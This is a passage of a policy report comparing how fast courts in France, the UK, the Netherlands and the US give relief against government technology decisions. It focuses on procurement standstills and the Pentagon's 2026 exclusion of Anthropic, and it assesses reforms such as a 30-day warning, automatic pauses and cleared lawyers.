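In both places, the judges issued their first orders before anyone outside the government fully understood the software. McMahon could see from the notices and the choice of grants that the cancellations probably targeted viewpoints, and Griffen could see that disabled people were going without care. The secrecy about the method mattered more later, when McMahon spent months getting the documents she needed for a final ruling. In late 2026, a Massachusetts judge criticized the government for deliberately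 slowing another grant dispute, as Law360 reported in *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

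## Emergency judges and standstill periods in Europe

France gives judges 48 hours to rule when someone claims that officials are violating a fundamental freedom. In the EU and the UK, public bodies generally have to wait before signing a contract so that a losing bidder can sue first. Both arrangements have failed some of the people they were meant to protect. In 2024 a French judge refused to lift a block on TikTok that the same court later ruled unlawful, and British judges used to let authorities sign the contract in about two out of three contested cases.

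### Forty-eight hours to rule

France has separate courts for disputes with the government. Administrative tribunals hear most cases first, and the Conseil d'État is the highest court. A 2000 law created the *référé-liberté*, an urgent procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms such as free speech and privacy. According to *Les procédures d'urgence ou référés*, a Conseil d'État leaflet for the public, an applicant must show that a judge needs to act almost immediately, that a fundamental freedom is at stake, and that the violation is both serious and obviously illegal.

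Usually one judge decides. The court can summon the parties by telephone, and the government may answer orally at the hearing. The judge can then order whatever is necessary to protect the freedom, normally as a temporary measure. The Conseil d'État also has 48 hours to decide an appeal, according to AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group.

"Obviously illegal" is a harder test than the American requirement of a probable win. An applicant with a strong but debatable claim can use a slower procedure, the *référé-suspension*, which requires urgency and serious doubt about whether the decision is legal. This procedure takes between 48 hours and a month or more.

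Tribunals received 11,449 applications under the faster procedure in 2025, according to the Conseil d'État's *Rapport public 2025*, while their ordinary cases took more than 16 months on average. But judges can miss the 48-hour target, as they did in two cases about technology.

### Drones over Paris

On March 18, 2020, the day after France's first Covid lockdown began, the Paris police started flying a drone every day to look for illegal gatherings. The press revealed this on April 25. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights group, sued on May 2. A tribunal judge rejected their request three days later, and they appealed.

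The day before the appeal hearing, the police put their rules for the drones in writing. Pilots were to fly at 80 to 100 meters and not use the zoom, and the drones no longer carried memory cards. In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), the judge accepted that flights under these rules would not seriously violate anyone's privacy. But the drones could still fly lower and zoom in, and nothing in the equipment stopped the police from identifying people. The judge therefore treated the images as personal data. The police could not collect such data without a regulation reviewed by France's data protection authority, so the judge ordered them to stop at once.

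Because the ruling depended on what the drones could do, the two groups did not have to prove that the police had identified anyone. The women photographed in Maine lost their first request partly because they lacked such proof.

The flights had lasted 61 days. The public did not know about them for the first 38 days, and the groups then took a week to sue. The courts took 16 days, much longer than the 48 hours allowed at each level but less time than in most of the American cases.

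The order also allowed the police to resume using drones if they got the regulation or made the drones unable to identify people. The police installed software to blur the images and went on to film protests. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État's *N° 446155* (2020) stopped this too, while parliament was debating a bill to allow police drones, as the BBC's *France bans use of drones to police protests in Paris* reported. Parliament eventually passed a law, and the government issued a decree under it. Because the decree contained safeguards, a judge refused to suspend it in May 2023, according to the Conseil d'État's *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l'ordre* (2023). The two groups had won three years' delay and some written limits.

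### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, on May 13, 2024, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. The next day the prime minister decided to block TikTok across the territory, and the block began on May 15. The same two groups and three individuals applied to the Conseil d'État on May 17.

The people challenging France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia did not know its legal basis until the government stated it in court. Lawyers had assumed that the government was using the state-of-emergency statute, which lets the interior minister block online services that promote terrorism. The government said that it relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that judges developed about a century ago. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024) argues that the government blocked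 the app first and looked for a legal basis afterwards.

The judge refused the request on May 23, six days after the applications, in the Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 494320* (2024). He held that the case was not urgent, so he never considered whether the block was legal. The applicants had argued that such a serious restriction on speech was urgent in itself, but he wanted evidence of why they needed help immediately. Other social networks, newspapers and television still worked. Six people had died in the unrest by then, and the government had promised to lift the block as soon as it ended.

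La Quadrature du Net complained that the court had been much less demanding in the drone case, where the judge found urgency simply because the police could film so many people so often. The comparison is fair, since the block affected a territory of 270,000 people around the clock. The riots probably explain the difference. French judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a case is urgent, so a dangerous situation can lead them to reject a request before they examine whether the measure is legal. A shop in Nouméa that took its orders through TikTok might have done better, because it could have shown its daily losses.

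The prime minister lifted the block on May 29. The groups had meanwhile filed an ordinary suit, which they won on April 1, 2025, ten months after the block ended. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 1er avril 2025* (2025) held that the prime minister was allowed to block TikTok at first, because it was spreading calls to violence very quickly and he had no milder technical measure ready. But the block could last only as long as he needed to find one, such as disabling some of the app's features. He had instead blocked the whole app for as long as the unrest continued.

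The two rulings are hard to reconcile. In May 2024 emergency relief was refused partly because the government had promised to restore TikTok when the unrest ended. In April 2025 the judges found the block unlawful largely because the prime minister had set no condition for lifting it other than the end of the unrest.

Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the decision could greatly expand the government's emergency powers, because it allows a prime minister to block a whole platform without a statute. A future government could announce a ten-day block, say that it is looking for alternatives, and end it before an ordinary case begins. The ruling should still help future applicants, because a judge with two days to rule can call a block "obviously illegal" much more confidently if a higher bench has already set the conditions. The American cases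 over the 2020 app bans ended without such guidance from a higher court.

### Waiting before signature

European rules delay the signing of a contract, whereas the American protest pause usually stops a contract that already exists. Under EU law, a public body must tell the losing bidders its decision and then wait out a standstill period before signing. If a bidder files a challenge in time, an automatic suspension extends the wait.

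| Rules | Standstill | When a claim suspends signature |
|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | 10 calendar days if the notice is electronic, usually 15 if not | If the bidder files before signature |
| UK, older procurements | 10 calendar days | If the bidder files before signature |
| UK, procurements since February 2025 | 8 working days | Only if the bidder files during the standstill |

EU countries must keep the suspension in place at least until a court or review body has ruled on temporary relief, and some keep it longer. A French judge has 20 days to decide a challenge of this kind, and the public body cannot sign the contract until the judge rules. German review chambers have five weeks, which they can extend.

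The UK's procedure is slower, so the authority often asks the High Court to lift the suspension before the trial. Under the older rules, which Local Government Lawyer's *Navigating automatic suspensions* summarizes, judges applied the ordinary test for an injunction. If money could compensate the losing bidder, the authority could usually sign the contract. Since most companies bid to make money, judges usually lifted the suspension. Jackson, Nail and Harrison's *Why the automatic suspension to prevent contract signature rarely remains in place* counts 16 rulings from 2017 to 2022, and judges lifted the suspension in 11 of them. The count leaves out disputes that the parties settled and suspensions that the authority never contested, so the share of all suspensions that stayed in place may have been higher.

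A company that should have won a public contract can end up with neither the contract nor damages. This happened to Braceurself, an orthodontics company. A judge let the National Health Service (NHS) sign with a competitor before the case was decided, reasoning that damages would be enough if Braceurself won its case. Braceurself later proved that it should have received the contract, but the court refused damages because the NHS's mistake was not "sufficiently serious".

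Even a bidder that kept the suspension in place usually had to promise to cover the other side's losses if it lost at trial. Camelot, which had run the National Lottery for decades, gave that risk as its main reason for dropping its appeal after a judge allowed the regulator to sign with a rival.

The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the injunction test. Judges must now consider the public interest in awarding contracts lawfully and in avoiding delay, along with suppliers' interests. The first ruling on the new test concerned hospital parking in Wales. NHS bodies announced on December 24, 2025, that they would replace Parkingeye, according to *The judgment in Parkingeye Ltd v Velindre University NHS Trust*, a note by the law firm Bevan Brittan. Parkingeye sued on January 19, during a standstill period that the parties had agreed to extend.

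In the High Court's *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust & Anor* (2026), Judge Keyser ruled on May 1 that the suspension should stay in place. He thought damages could in principle compensate Parkingeye, which under the old test would probably have been enough to lift the suspension. But he held that the public generally has an interest in settling a dispute over an award before anyone signs, and that an authority needs a very persuasive reason to sign sooner. He gave little weight to the benefit of better parking services because the existing ones would continue.

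Conventus Law's *Lifting The Automatic Suspension Under The Procurement Act 2023* treats the decision as a significant change in favor of suppliers, but it is one judge's reading, and the NHS bodies sought permission to appeal. The suspension also lets Parkingeye, the existing supplier, keep the work in the meantime. American critics of bid protests object that this kind of delay gives existing suppliers an incentive to challenge awards.

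### Defense and security exemptions

The EU's separate directive on defense procurement has the same ten-day standstill. A government can avoid the standstill by excluding a contract from the directive, either because the contract concerns intelligence work or because the EU treaty lets countries protect their essential security interests. EU judges read the treaty exception narrowly and expect the government to prove that it needs the exception.

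UK officials have more discretion. They can award a contract directly in an extreme emergency without a standstill, and can exempt a contract from the 2023 Act if they decide that national security requires it. For contracts still under the Act, a judge deciding whether to lift a suspension must consider defense and security. The ministry has to persuade the judge to lift the suspension before it can sign, whereas an American agency can override the protest pause on its own.

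The UK can also exclude a supplier from public contracts, including on national-security grounds, by adding it to a debarment list. According to the government's guide *Module 8 remedies procurement oversight and the debarment list*, the ordinary procurement remedies do not cover these decisions. The Act instead sets a separate standstill. A minister must wait eight working days before adding a company to the list, so that the company can first ask the High Court to suspend the decision. Anthropic had no chance to ask a court to suspend its designation before it took effect.

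### Two slow rulings on automated systems

European courts are sometimes slow. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records on work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to pick out people who might be committing welfare fraud. The law behind it dated from 2014. Several civil society groups sued in March 2018, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them almost two years later, on February 5, 2020.

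The Dutch government had refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. The judges answered that without the model nobody could check whether the system discriminated, which was a particular concern because the government had used the system in poor neighborhoods. They held that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and could no longer apply. The government did not appeal. The ruling came before SyRI had spread beyond a few cities.

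Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. It deleted faces that matched nobody on the list, so Bridges could not prove it had scanned his, but the police did not dispute his right to sue. He filed in October 2018, lost in September 2019 and won on appeal on August 11, 2020.

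The Court of Appeal found that the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police from checking. Bridges received only a declaration that the use had been unlawful. The police had already scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, and they later resumed using the technology under new policies.

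### What American courts could adopt

Congress could require a standstill before a contract is signed without changing how courts work. A standstill would have helped ATP Gov, the satellite terminal company whose protest succeeded too late. The 2018 Act already makes agencies wait before they exclude a supplier, except in an emergency. Congress could give a judge a few days to test the claim of urgency before an agency can use that exception, but a dangerous supplier would keep its access for those days.

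A 48-hour deadline would add less. American judges can already rule that fast, as they did on the WeChat and TikTok bans in 2020. France's procedure also depends on specialist judges who handle urgent cases against the government every day, and on one high court that can settle conflicting rulings within a couple of weeks. A deadline for more than 600 American trial judges would produce quick orders, but appeals would still take months. The US Supreme Court could more easily copy the French habit of giving reasons. The French judge who refused to unblock TikTok gave his reasons within six days, while the justices took 35 days to rule on the Social Security data and gave almost none.

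The SyRI case would be the hardest to reproduce in the United States. Dutch law allowed the groups to sue in the public interest, but the standing requirement in US federal courts comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove it. State courts are not bound by that requirement, so a state could let a welfare rights group challenge a benefits algorithm before anyone has lost money. For federal systems, the Dutch judges' treatment of secrecy is more useful. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American judge can refuse to uphold a decision that the agency will not explain, as long as the plaintiff has standing.

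## How the cases compare: days to relief and what had changed by then

The table compares 24 of the decisions described so far, in order of how long people waited for a court to stop or limit each one. The days run from the decision, because harm can begin before anyone sues. The table omits the pending cases over face scans, protesters' records and visa holders' posts.

| Case | Decision | Took effect | First court relief | Final ruling or other end | Harm that remained |
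|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | February 27, 2026 | Same day | March 26, 2026 (27 days; in force after 34) | August 27, 2026 (181 days) | Some customers had switched |
| Social Security data | Early February 2025 | At once | March 20, 2025 (about 6 weeks) | None by June 26, 2026 | Staff had read and shared records |
| WeChat ban | August 6, 2020 | Due September 20, 2020 | September 19, 2020 (44 days) | Dropped in summer 2021 | Little |
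| TikTok ban of 2020 | August 6, 2020 | Due September 27, 2020 | September 27, 2020 (52 days) | Dropped in summer 2021 | Some creators had left |
| Xiaomi | January 14, 2021 | Due March 15, 2021 | March 12, 2021 (57 days) | Settled in May 2021 | Little |
| WuXi AppTec | June 8, 2026 | Contract ban June 30, 2026 | August 7, 2026 (60 days) | Off the list November 10, 2026 (155 days) | Customers had moved projects |
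| Paris police drones | March 18, 2020 | Same day | May 18, 2020 (61 days) | Same order | Two months of filming |
| JEDI | October 25, 2019 | Main work due February 11, 2020 | February 13, 2020 (111 days) | Canceled July 6, 2021 (620 days) | Years without a shared cloud |
| Humanities grants | April 1–3, 2025 | Same days | July 25, 2025 (about 114 days) | May 7, 2026 (about 400 days) | Lost research time |
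| Palantir | December 2015 | No award made | Late 2016 (about 10 months) | September 2018 (33 months) | Little |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | Same month | Early 2017 (about 13 months) | May 2018 (28 months) | Missed care |
| SyRI | 2014 | 2014 | February 5, 2020 (over 5 years) | Same ruling | Searches already run |
| Anthropic, Washington | March 3, 2026 | On notice, March 4 | None | September 25, 2026 (206 days); rehearing request pending | Canceled contracts, removed software |
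| TikTok law | April 24, 2024 | January 19, 2025 | None | January 17, 2025 (268 days) | None before the ruling |
| TikTok in New Caledonia | May 14, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | None | April 1, 2025 (322 days) | Two weeks without the app |
| Kaspersky law | December 12, 2017 | October 1, 2018 | None | November 30, 2018 (353 days) | Lost federal customers |
| Huawei | August 2018 | August 2019 and August 2020 | None | February 18, 2020 (18 months) | Six months of the first ban |
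| Hesai | January 31, 2024 | Contract ban June 30, 2026 | None | August 18, 2026 (930 days) | Lost business |
| Robodebt | 2016 | 2016 | None | Conceded November 27, 2019 (over 3 years) | Years of unlawful demands |
| Face recognition in Cardiff | 2017 | 2017 | None | August 11, 2020 (about 3 years) | About 500,000 faces scanned |
| DJI | October 2022 | Contract ban June 30, 2026 | None | Partial win August 14, 2026 (46 months) | Almost four years on the list |
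| Michigan benefits software | October 2013 | Same month | None | Settled in 2017; damages approved in 2024 | Years without seized money |
| Percipient | January 2021 | Same month | None | January 12, 2026 (5 years) | The disputed order was nearly over |
| NSA phone records | May 24, 2006 | Same day | None in force | May 7, 2015 (3,270 days) | Searches already run |

Courts stopped or limited half of these decisions, with a median wait of about 60 days. The length of the wait mattered less than whether the decision had taken effect before the court acted. Xiaomi got its injunction after 57 days, and Americans could trade its shares throughout because the investment ban had not started. The order against police drones in Paris came after 61 days, when the police had already been filming Parisians for two months.

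In five of the 12 decisions without relief, the plaintiff lost: Anthropic in Washington, TikTok in 2025, Kaspersky, Huawei and Percipient. Faster courts would mostly have reached the same result sooner. In another five, a court found that the government had acted unlawfully, or the government admitted it, but no order had protected anyone in the meantime. These are the clearest failures of timing: the phone records, Hesai's listing, Robodebt, face recognition in Cardiff and the TikTok block in New Caledonia.

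Governments can quite easily restore permission to do business. After the March injunction, the General Services Administration put Anthropic back on its AI platform and its government-wide supply contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). But a court can't make a drug company return to WuXi, or give a disabled woman in Arkansas the care she missed in 2016.

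### The decisions missing from the table

The table can't show how often courts act in time, because it covers prominent disputes in which most plaintiffs had good lawyers or the support of a campaign group. It leaves out every decision that nobody challenged, such as an agency's choice to accept a chatbot for $1 a year. Some of those decisions were probably lawful and popular. Others may have harmed people who never learned about them or could not afford to sue, so the share of harmful decisions that a court stops is probably well below half.

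The selection can also make courts look slower than they are. Protesters got some relief in roughly 900 of the cases GAO closed in fiscal year 2025, usually because the agency conceded without a ruling. The table includes none of those quick concessions.

Some decisions end before a court could grant relief. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had lasted 18 days, less than the shortest wait for relief in the table.

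### How quickly the government adopts AI

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users that month. By June it had 1.5 million on the platform, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop (2026). By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that the platform had passed a million unique users within about two months, so a court that took the median 60 days to issue a first order would have acted after about a million people had used the system.

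But many of them were not using it much. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts each since December. Someone who asks a chatbot a question or two a week can easily move to another one. By April, defense staff had also built 100,000 agents on the platform, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps (DefenseScoop, 2026). These may be harder to replace, because moving an agent to another company's model may require new instructions and tests.

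Adding a supplier took much longer than adding users. The Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in July 2025, and Google's Gemini reached GenAI.mil about five months later. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but the Pentagon did not announce access until August 31, 203 days later. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, so a court can sometimes finish a case while the government is still adding a new product.

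The Pentagon also found replacements for Anthropic while the case was pending. By May 1 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was 18 days before the D.C. Circuit heard argument. The Service lists the cost of switching from one AI model to another among the questions lawmakers might ask. A judge who orders an agency to take back an old supplier also needs to know how much work the switch would take.

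### Three models during one lawsuit

Anthropic released three models between March 9, when it sued, and September 25, when the D.C. Circuit ruled. In April it gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, three weeks after oral argument. The case lasted more than three times as long as the gap of about two months between the two releases. The number of new models would be higher if it included those from other developers.

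The new models did not make the ruling obsolete, because the dispute was about Anthropic's contract terms and whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Neither depended on a particular version of Claude. Suppose instead that a veterans' hospital stopped using a model because it misread 4 percent of X-ray reports, and the developer sued. If the developer released a better model two months later, a judge deciding the case in month seven would be ruling on a product the hospital no longer wanted. The government could then argue that the case was moot, and the developer would have to start again with the new version.

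### Explanations for timely relief

Public notice is the most obvious requirement for timely review. The NSA collected phone records for seven years before anyone could prove it, while WeChat's users knew about the order against the app on the day the President signed it in 2020. Notice allows people to go to court, but it doesn't guarantee relief. Everyone in New Caledonia knew about the TikTok block in 2024, and the judge refused to lift it.

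Money seems to matter less than one might expect in winning early relief. Amazon could post $42 million in security to stop JEDI in 2020, but a new nonprofit of WeChat users won an injunction 29 days after it sued, and DJI got no relief despite dominating the drone market. Money probably matters more when a case drags on. A start-up that sold only to the military might have gone bankrupt before the first ruling. Anthropic could afford to keep fighting over a Pentagon agreement worth at most $200 million because its revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service, was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

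Standing has a stronger effect. Percipient spent three years litigating whether it could sue, and the courts never reached its actual complaint. Amazon had standing because it was a losing bidder. Standing doesn't guarantee an order, though. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm but still refused a stay.

A delay before the decision took effect helped Xiaomi in 2021, as it had helped the apps in 2020. Kaspersky had a much longer delay in 2018 but lost, because a delay gives the judge more time to rule but doesn't strengthen the plaintiff's case. Anthropic had no delay in February 2026 and still won an injunction within a month, though some of its customers had left by then.

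A thin official record also helped Xiaomi, whose listing rested on a two-page memo. But a longer record does not guarantee a win for the government. The Pentagon wrote 23 pages about WuXi in 2026 and lost because it had misread a percentage. Anthropic's Washington case counts against the thin-record explanation, because the Pentagon won there with largely the same four-page memo that had failed in San Francisco.

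Those two cases are the best evidence that the judge's view of the security stakes matters. Judge Lin called the Pentagon's case an "empty invocation of national security", while the D.C. Circuit thought such assessments deserved more deference, as CCIA pointed out. Both cases involved the same company and officials, although the statutes and the actions under review differed. Xiaomi's case fits this explanation less well, because Judge Contreras accepted that he owed the Pentagon extra deference but still blocked its decision.

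There are too few cases to separate these influences properly. Xiaomi had public notice, money, standing, a gap and a weak memo, so its victory supports nearly every theory. Some of the theories are also circular, because outsiders usually learn that a record was thin, or that a judge doubted the threat, from the ruling that these facts are supposed to explain. Notice, standing and a gap are easier to check beforehand, and Congress can do more about them than about how much a judge trusts the military.

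### Thirty days' warning

Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a longer warning in June 2026. His amendment to the annual defense bill, in a package from the House Armed Services Committee (2026), would rewrite § 3252, the older of the two statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic. Before excluding an American company, or another supplier not known to be under foreign control, the Pentagon would have to:

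- tell the company that it was considering an exclusion;
- give it an unclassified summary of the reasons, detailed enough to answer;
- wait 30 days for a response;
- set out for Congress the evidence and the milder options it had considered.

The amendment would also bar the Pentagon from using § 3252 against such a company for refusing contract terms that an official proposed. This rule may matter more than the warning, because it would have ruled out the § 3252 designation of Anthropic without any argument about motive or the meaning of "adversary".

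Industry groups want similar restraint. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects that the Pentagon skipped steps Congress required. The associations' members had spent weeks trying to work out what officials' social media posts meant. Under federal contracting rules, an exclusion can cover anything a company uses to perform the contract, so a firm that had used Claude to build a product for the military did not know whether it had to rebuild that product. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that CCIA's president again called for "proper procedure" after Anthropic lost in September. These groups have an interest in the outcome because they represent companies that could face the same treatment.

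Military urgency is the most serious objection to a warning. A hostile supplier could use the 30 days' notice to destroy evidence or hide a flaw in its next update. Even an honest one might withdraw engineers a unit needed in wartime. The amendment would therefore let the Pentagon act at once against an "imminent national security threat" if it explains why to Congress and the company within three days. That is stricter than the 2018 Act, which sets no fixed deadline. But the Secretary would still decide alone whether a threat was imminent, and in March Hegseth justified his claim of urgency in one sentence.

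Another weakness is that the amendment leaves the 2018 Act as it is, so the Pentagon could keep using that statute, which already requires 30 days' notice except in urgent cases. The amendment also keeps § 3252, which Rozenshtein noted bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its reasons. It gives courts no new role during the 30 days, and judges can usually review only final decisions, so a company might have to use the time to persuade the officials who wanted to exclude it. A waiting period after the decision, like the UK's eight working days before debarment, would be more useful to a company that wants a judge to step in.

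A proposal from Representative Elise Stefanik in the same package would expand supply chain powers. It would refer companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to an interagency council, which could recommend excluding them from purchases across the government. The wider ban would close an obvious gap if the listing was right, but if the Pentagon made another mistake like the one about WuXi's shareholder, more agencies would act on it before a judge could correct it.

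The wider defense bill passed the House by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A 50–46 Senate vote failed to bring that chamber's version to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the two chambers were still reconciling their bills in early October. If the final act includes the Whitesides amendment, it will protect the next company in Anthropic's position more than Anthropic itself.

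### Automatic pauses and fixed deadlines

An automatic pause already protects many losing bidders at GAO, and European rules delay the signing of contracts. Congress could extend the idea to suppliers facing exclusion, but the length of the pause would matter a lot. If the UK's eight-working-day pause had applied to Anthropic from March 4, it would have ended on March 16, five days after the company asked for a stay. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that request until April 8, so the pause would have helped only if it had continued until then.

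If filing a case stops an exclusion, every excluded supplier will file one, however weak its argument, which is a good reason to be cautious about automatic pauses. Congress has been discouraging contract protests for the same reason. *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reports that the 2026 defense act lets defense agencies withhold payments from existing contractors that protest awards to competitors. Pausing an exclusion could also leave a compromised product inside a military network.

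A narrower pause would reduce that danger. From the first day, the agency could stop installing the product and refuse updates, but it would have to wait before canceling existing contracts or telling other companies to cut ties. The supplier would keep most of its customers, and the military would not have to accept new code from a company it distrusted. A pause like this would not work for a product that needs daily updates, such as antivirus software, and it would not stop customers from leaving as soon as they heard about the dispute.

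Fixed deadlines for rulings have a mixed record. GAO decided every protest within its 100-day limit in fiscal year 2026, while French judges missed their 48-hour limit in both technology cases described earlier. A 100-day limit would have required a decision on Anthropic's petition by June 17, 77 days before the Pentagon's removal period ended. But on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider the exclusion, so the judges would have had only two weeks to deal with that new decision and the arguments about it.

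Rushed judges may make mistakes, or defer to the government because they have no time to check its claims. Justice Gorsuch complained of this pressure in the TikTok case in 2025. A deadline makes more sense for the first request for relief than for the final ruling, because a wrong temporary order does limited damage if a court can correct it in a month, but a wrong precedent may last for decades. The court should also have to give a page or two of reasons, because otherwise a busy court could meet the deadline with an unexplained refusal.

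### Cleared lawyers, technical advisers and inventories

Security-cleared lawyers could help when the government relies on secret evidence. In Britain, lawyers called special advocates can read such evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who can't see it. DJI might benefit from a special advocate, since a judge still has to decide how much of the Pentagon's classified reasoning DJI's own lawyers may read. The Whitesides amendment would instead send secret details to congressional committees, which can't suspend an exclusion.

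The main drawback is that a special advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the client. Suppose the government has secret evidence that someone in a drone maker's Rotterdam office copied military flight data one night in May. The advocate can't ask the company who was in the office that night, so she may miss an innocent explanation that any manager could have given her. She can still argue that the evidence is weak or that the government has no good reason to keep it secret.

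In Anthropic's cases, a neutral technical adviser would probably have been more useful. The judges disagreed about how seriously to take the risk that the company would hide something in a future model, and an adviser could have told both courts what the Pentagon's tests can detect. But judges normally review an agency's decision based on the documents its officials had at the time, and an adviser could end up replacing the military's judgment with her own. She should explain the technology and let officials decide how much risk is acceptable. Courts would also need a list of advisers who already have security clearances, since getting a clearance can take longer than an emergency motion.

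Published inventories of AI systems would make some secret programs public sooner. Under a 2020 executive order, civilian agencies list their uses of AI every year, but the order exempts defense and intelligence work. An annual list is also slow compared with the growth of GenAI.mil. Agencies could instead publish an entry naming the vendor and the kinds of data the system collects before they first use it on the public.

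Police and intelligence officials can reasonably object that such entries would help people evade surveillance. An entry saying that immigration agents use a face-recognition app would reveal little to someone an agent is already photographing, but naming the phone company that supplies call records to the NSA would reveal much more. The larger limitation for plaintiffs is that an inventory describes the system and not the people in it, so it would not have told Colleen Fagan whether immigration agents in Maine had kept her picture.
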